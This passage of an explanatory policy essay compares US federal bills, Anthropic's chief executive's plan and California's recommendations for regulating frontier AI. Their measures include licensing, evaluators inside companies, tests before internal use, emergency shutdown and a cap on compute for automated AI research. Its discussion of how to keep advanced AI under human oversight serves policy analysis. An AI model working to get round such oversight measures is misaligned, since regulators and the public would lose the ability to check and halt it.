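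A law against harmful uses still applies to people who download a model, but the police lose a source of evidence because no company has a record of those users' prompts. A ban on planning agents becomes very hard to enforce, because people can add tools and a memory to the model at home. Rules for companies can influence the decision to publish the weights, for example by making a developer liable for the consequences, but they can't be used to recall copies. American inspectors also have no access to companies in China, which publish many of the best open models.

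Slower progress in the United States might slow Chinese developers too, because they learn from American models and methods and would have less to learn from if American companies held models back. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. This weakens the objection that American rules would give China the lead, though the estimate depends on how much copying contributes to Chinese progress.

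Only society's defences work equally well against open and closed models. Howard would add that open models help defenders, since more people can find and fix weaknesses. This is probably true for software but less clear for biology, where someone may finish designing a pathogen long before a vaccine is ready. As the gap between open and closed models narrows, more of the available money should go to defences.

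### What Congress, California and Amodei would target

Hashim and colleagues compare three serious bills on frontier AI before the US Congress in December 2026. None has passed. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They would all let states keep stronger laws.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his own plan on 30 November. California's governor has also made recommendations, which Wiblin describes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. The five proposals focus on different things.

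| Proposal | Main target | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The release of a model | A licence before an advanced model goes on sale or becomes public |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | The developer's safety practices and its models | Checks by independent organisations, with no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act | The model, the company and the pace of research | Government evaluators inside companies, tests before internal use, liability for unintended actions, possible limits on growth in ability |
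| Amodei's plan | The strongest models and their use in building successors | Risk assessments before training, outside tests, evaluators inside companies, a waiting period |
| California's recommendations | The company and its automated research | Continuous independent oversight, emergency shutdown, a possible cap on computation for AI that does AI research |

The MONITOR Act is the closest to a traditional product licence. A licence would stop a company from selling a model that helps people make weapons, but a model can do harm inside the company before anyone applies to release it. To address this, the SAFE AI Act would also require tests before internal use. It would let the regulator require meaningful human oversight of AI research too, which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automating that research.

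The FRONTIER Act is more flexible. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the version introduced in July as basing duties on what a system can do, while WLRN describes the Act's audits and assessments as depending on a company's revenue and resources; a law can use both criteria. The revised bill's weakness is that independent organisations would check developers without a binding federal safety standard to check them against.

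Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a much simpler bill, which would permanently ban "superintelligence". WLRN reports that they define this partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities. The ban would cover a dangerous system whatever it is built from. But people would keep arguing about when a model had met the definition, because models already exceed nearly everyone at mathematics while failing at household tasks such as laundry.

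Amodei wants companies to assess risks before they train a model or use it internally, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The plan also includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is allowed to help build the next one. During that time, people could study the model while it had little chance to influence its successor. Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

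The plan is meant to cover only companies at or near the frontier, but it does not define where the frontier begins. UA.News reports that Amodei specifies neither a number of operations nor a level of ability and would leave the threshold to the regulator. He also prefers limits based on ability to limits on computation, which makes sense after Kaplan's disclosure. Developers cannot know whether the rules cover them until the regulator decides, and a regulator under political pressure could set a very generous threshold.

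There is also reason to read Anthropic's proposals with care. In October, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that a leaked draft bill the company had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous models harder to block. Amodei's November plan is tougher, but the company's position once a bill comes up for a vote will be better evidence of what it wants.

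California's recommendations would cap the computing power that a company's AI systems may use for AI research. The cap would limit an activity, so it would apply however small each model was. It would slow automated research directly, which a threshold for single training runs cannot do. Better algorithms would still weaken the cap over time, because the same amount of computation would produce more research, so the state would have to keep lowering it.

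Timing may matter as much as the choice of target. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three federal bills, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If it became law in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, but the AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027. The Commerce Secretary's power to order an emergency halt would begin almost immediately, but for the first 18 months the government would have few of the inspectors and tests it needed to recognise a dangerous model.
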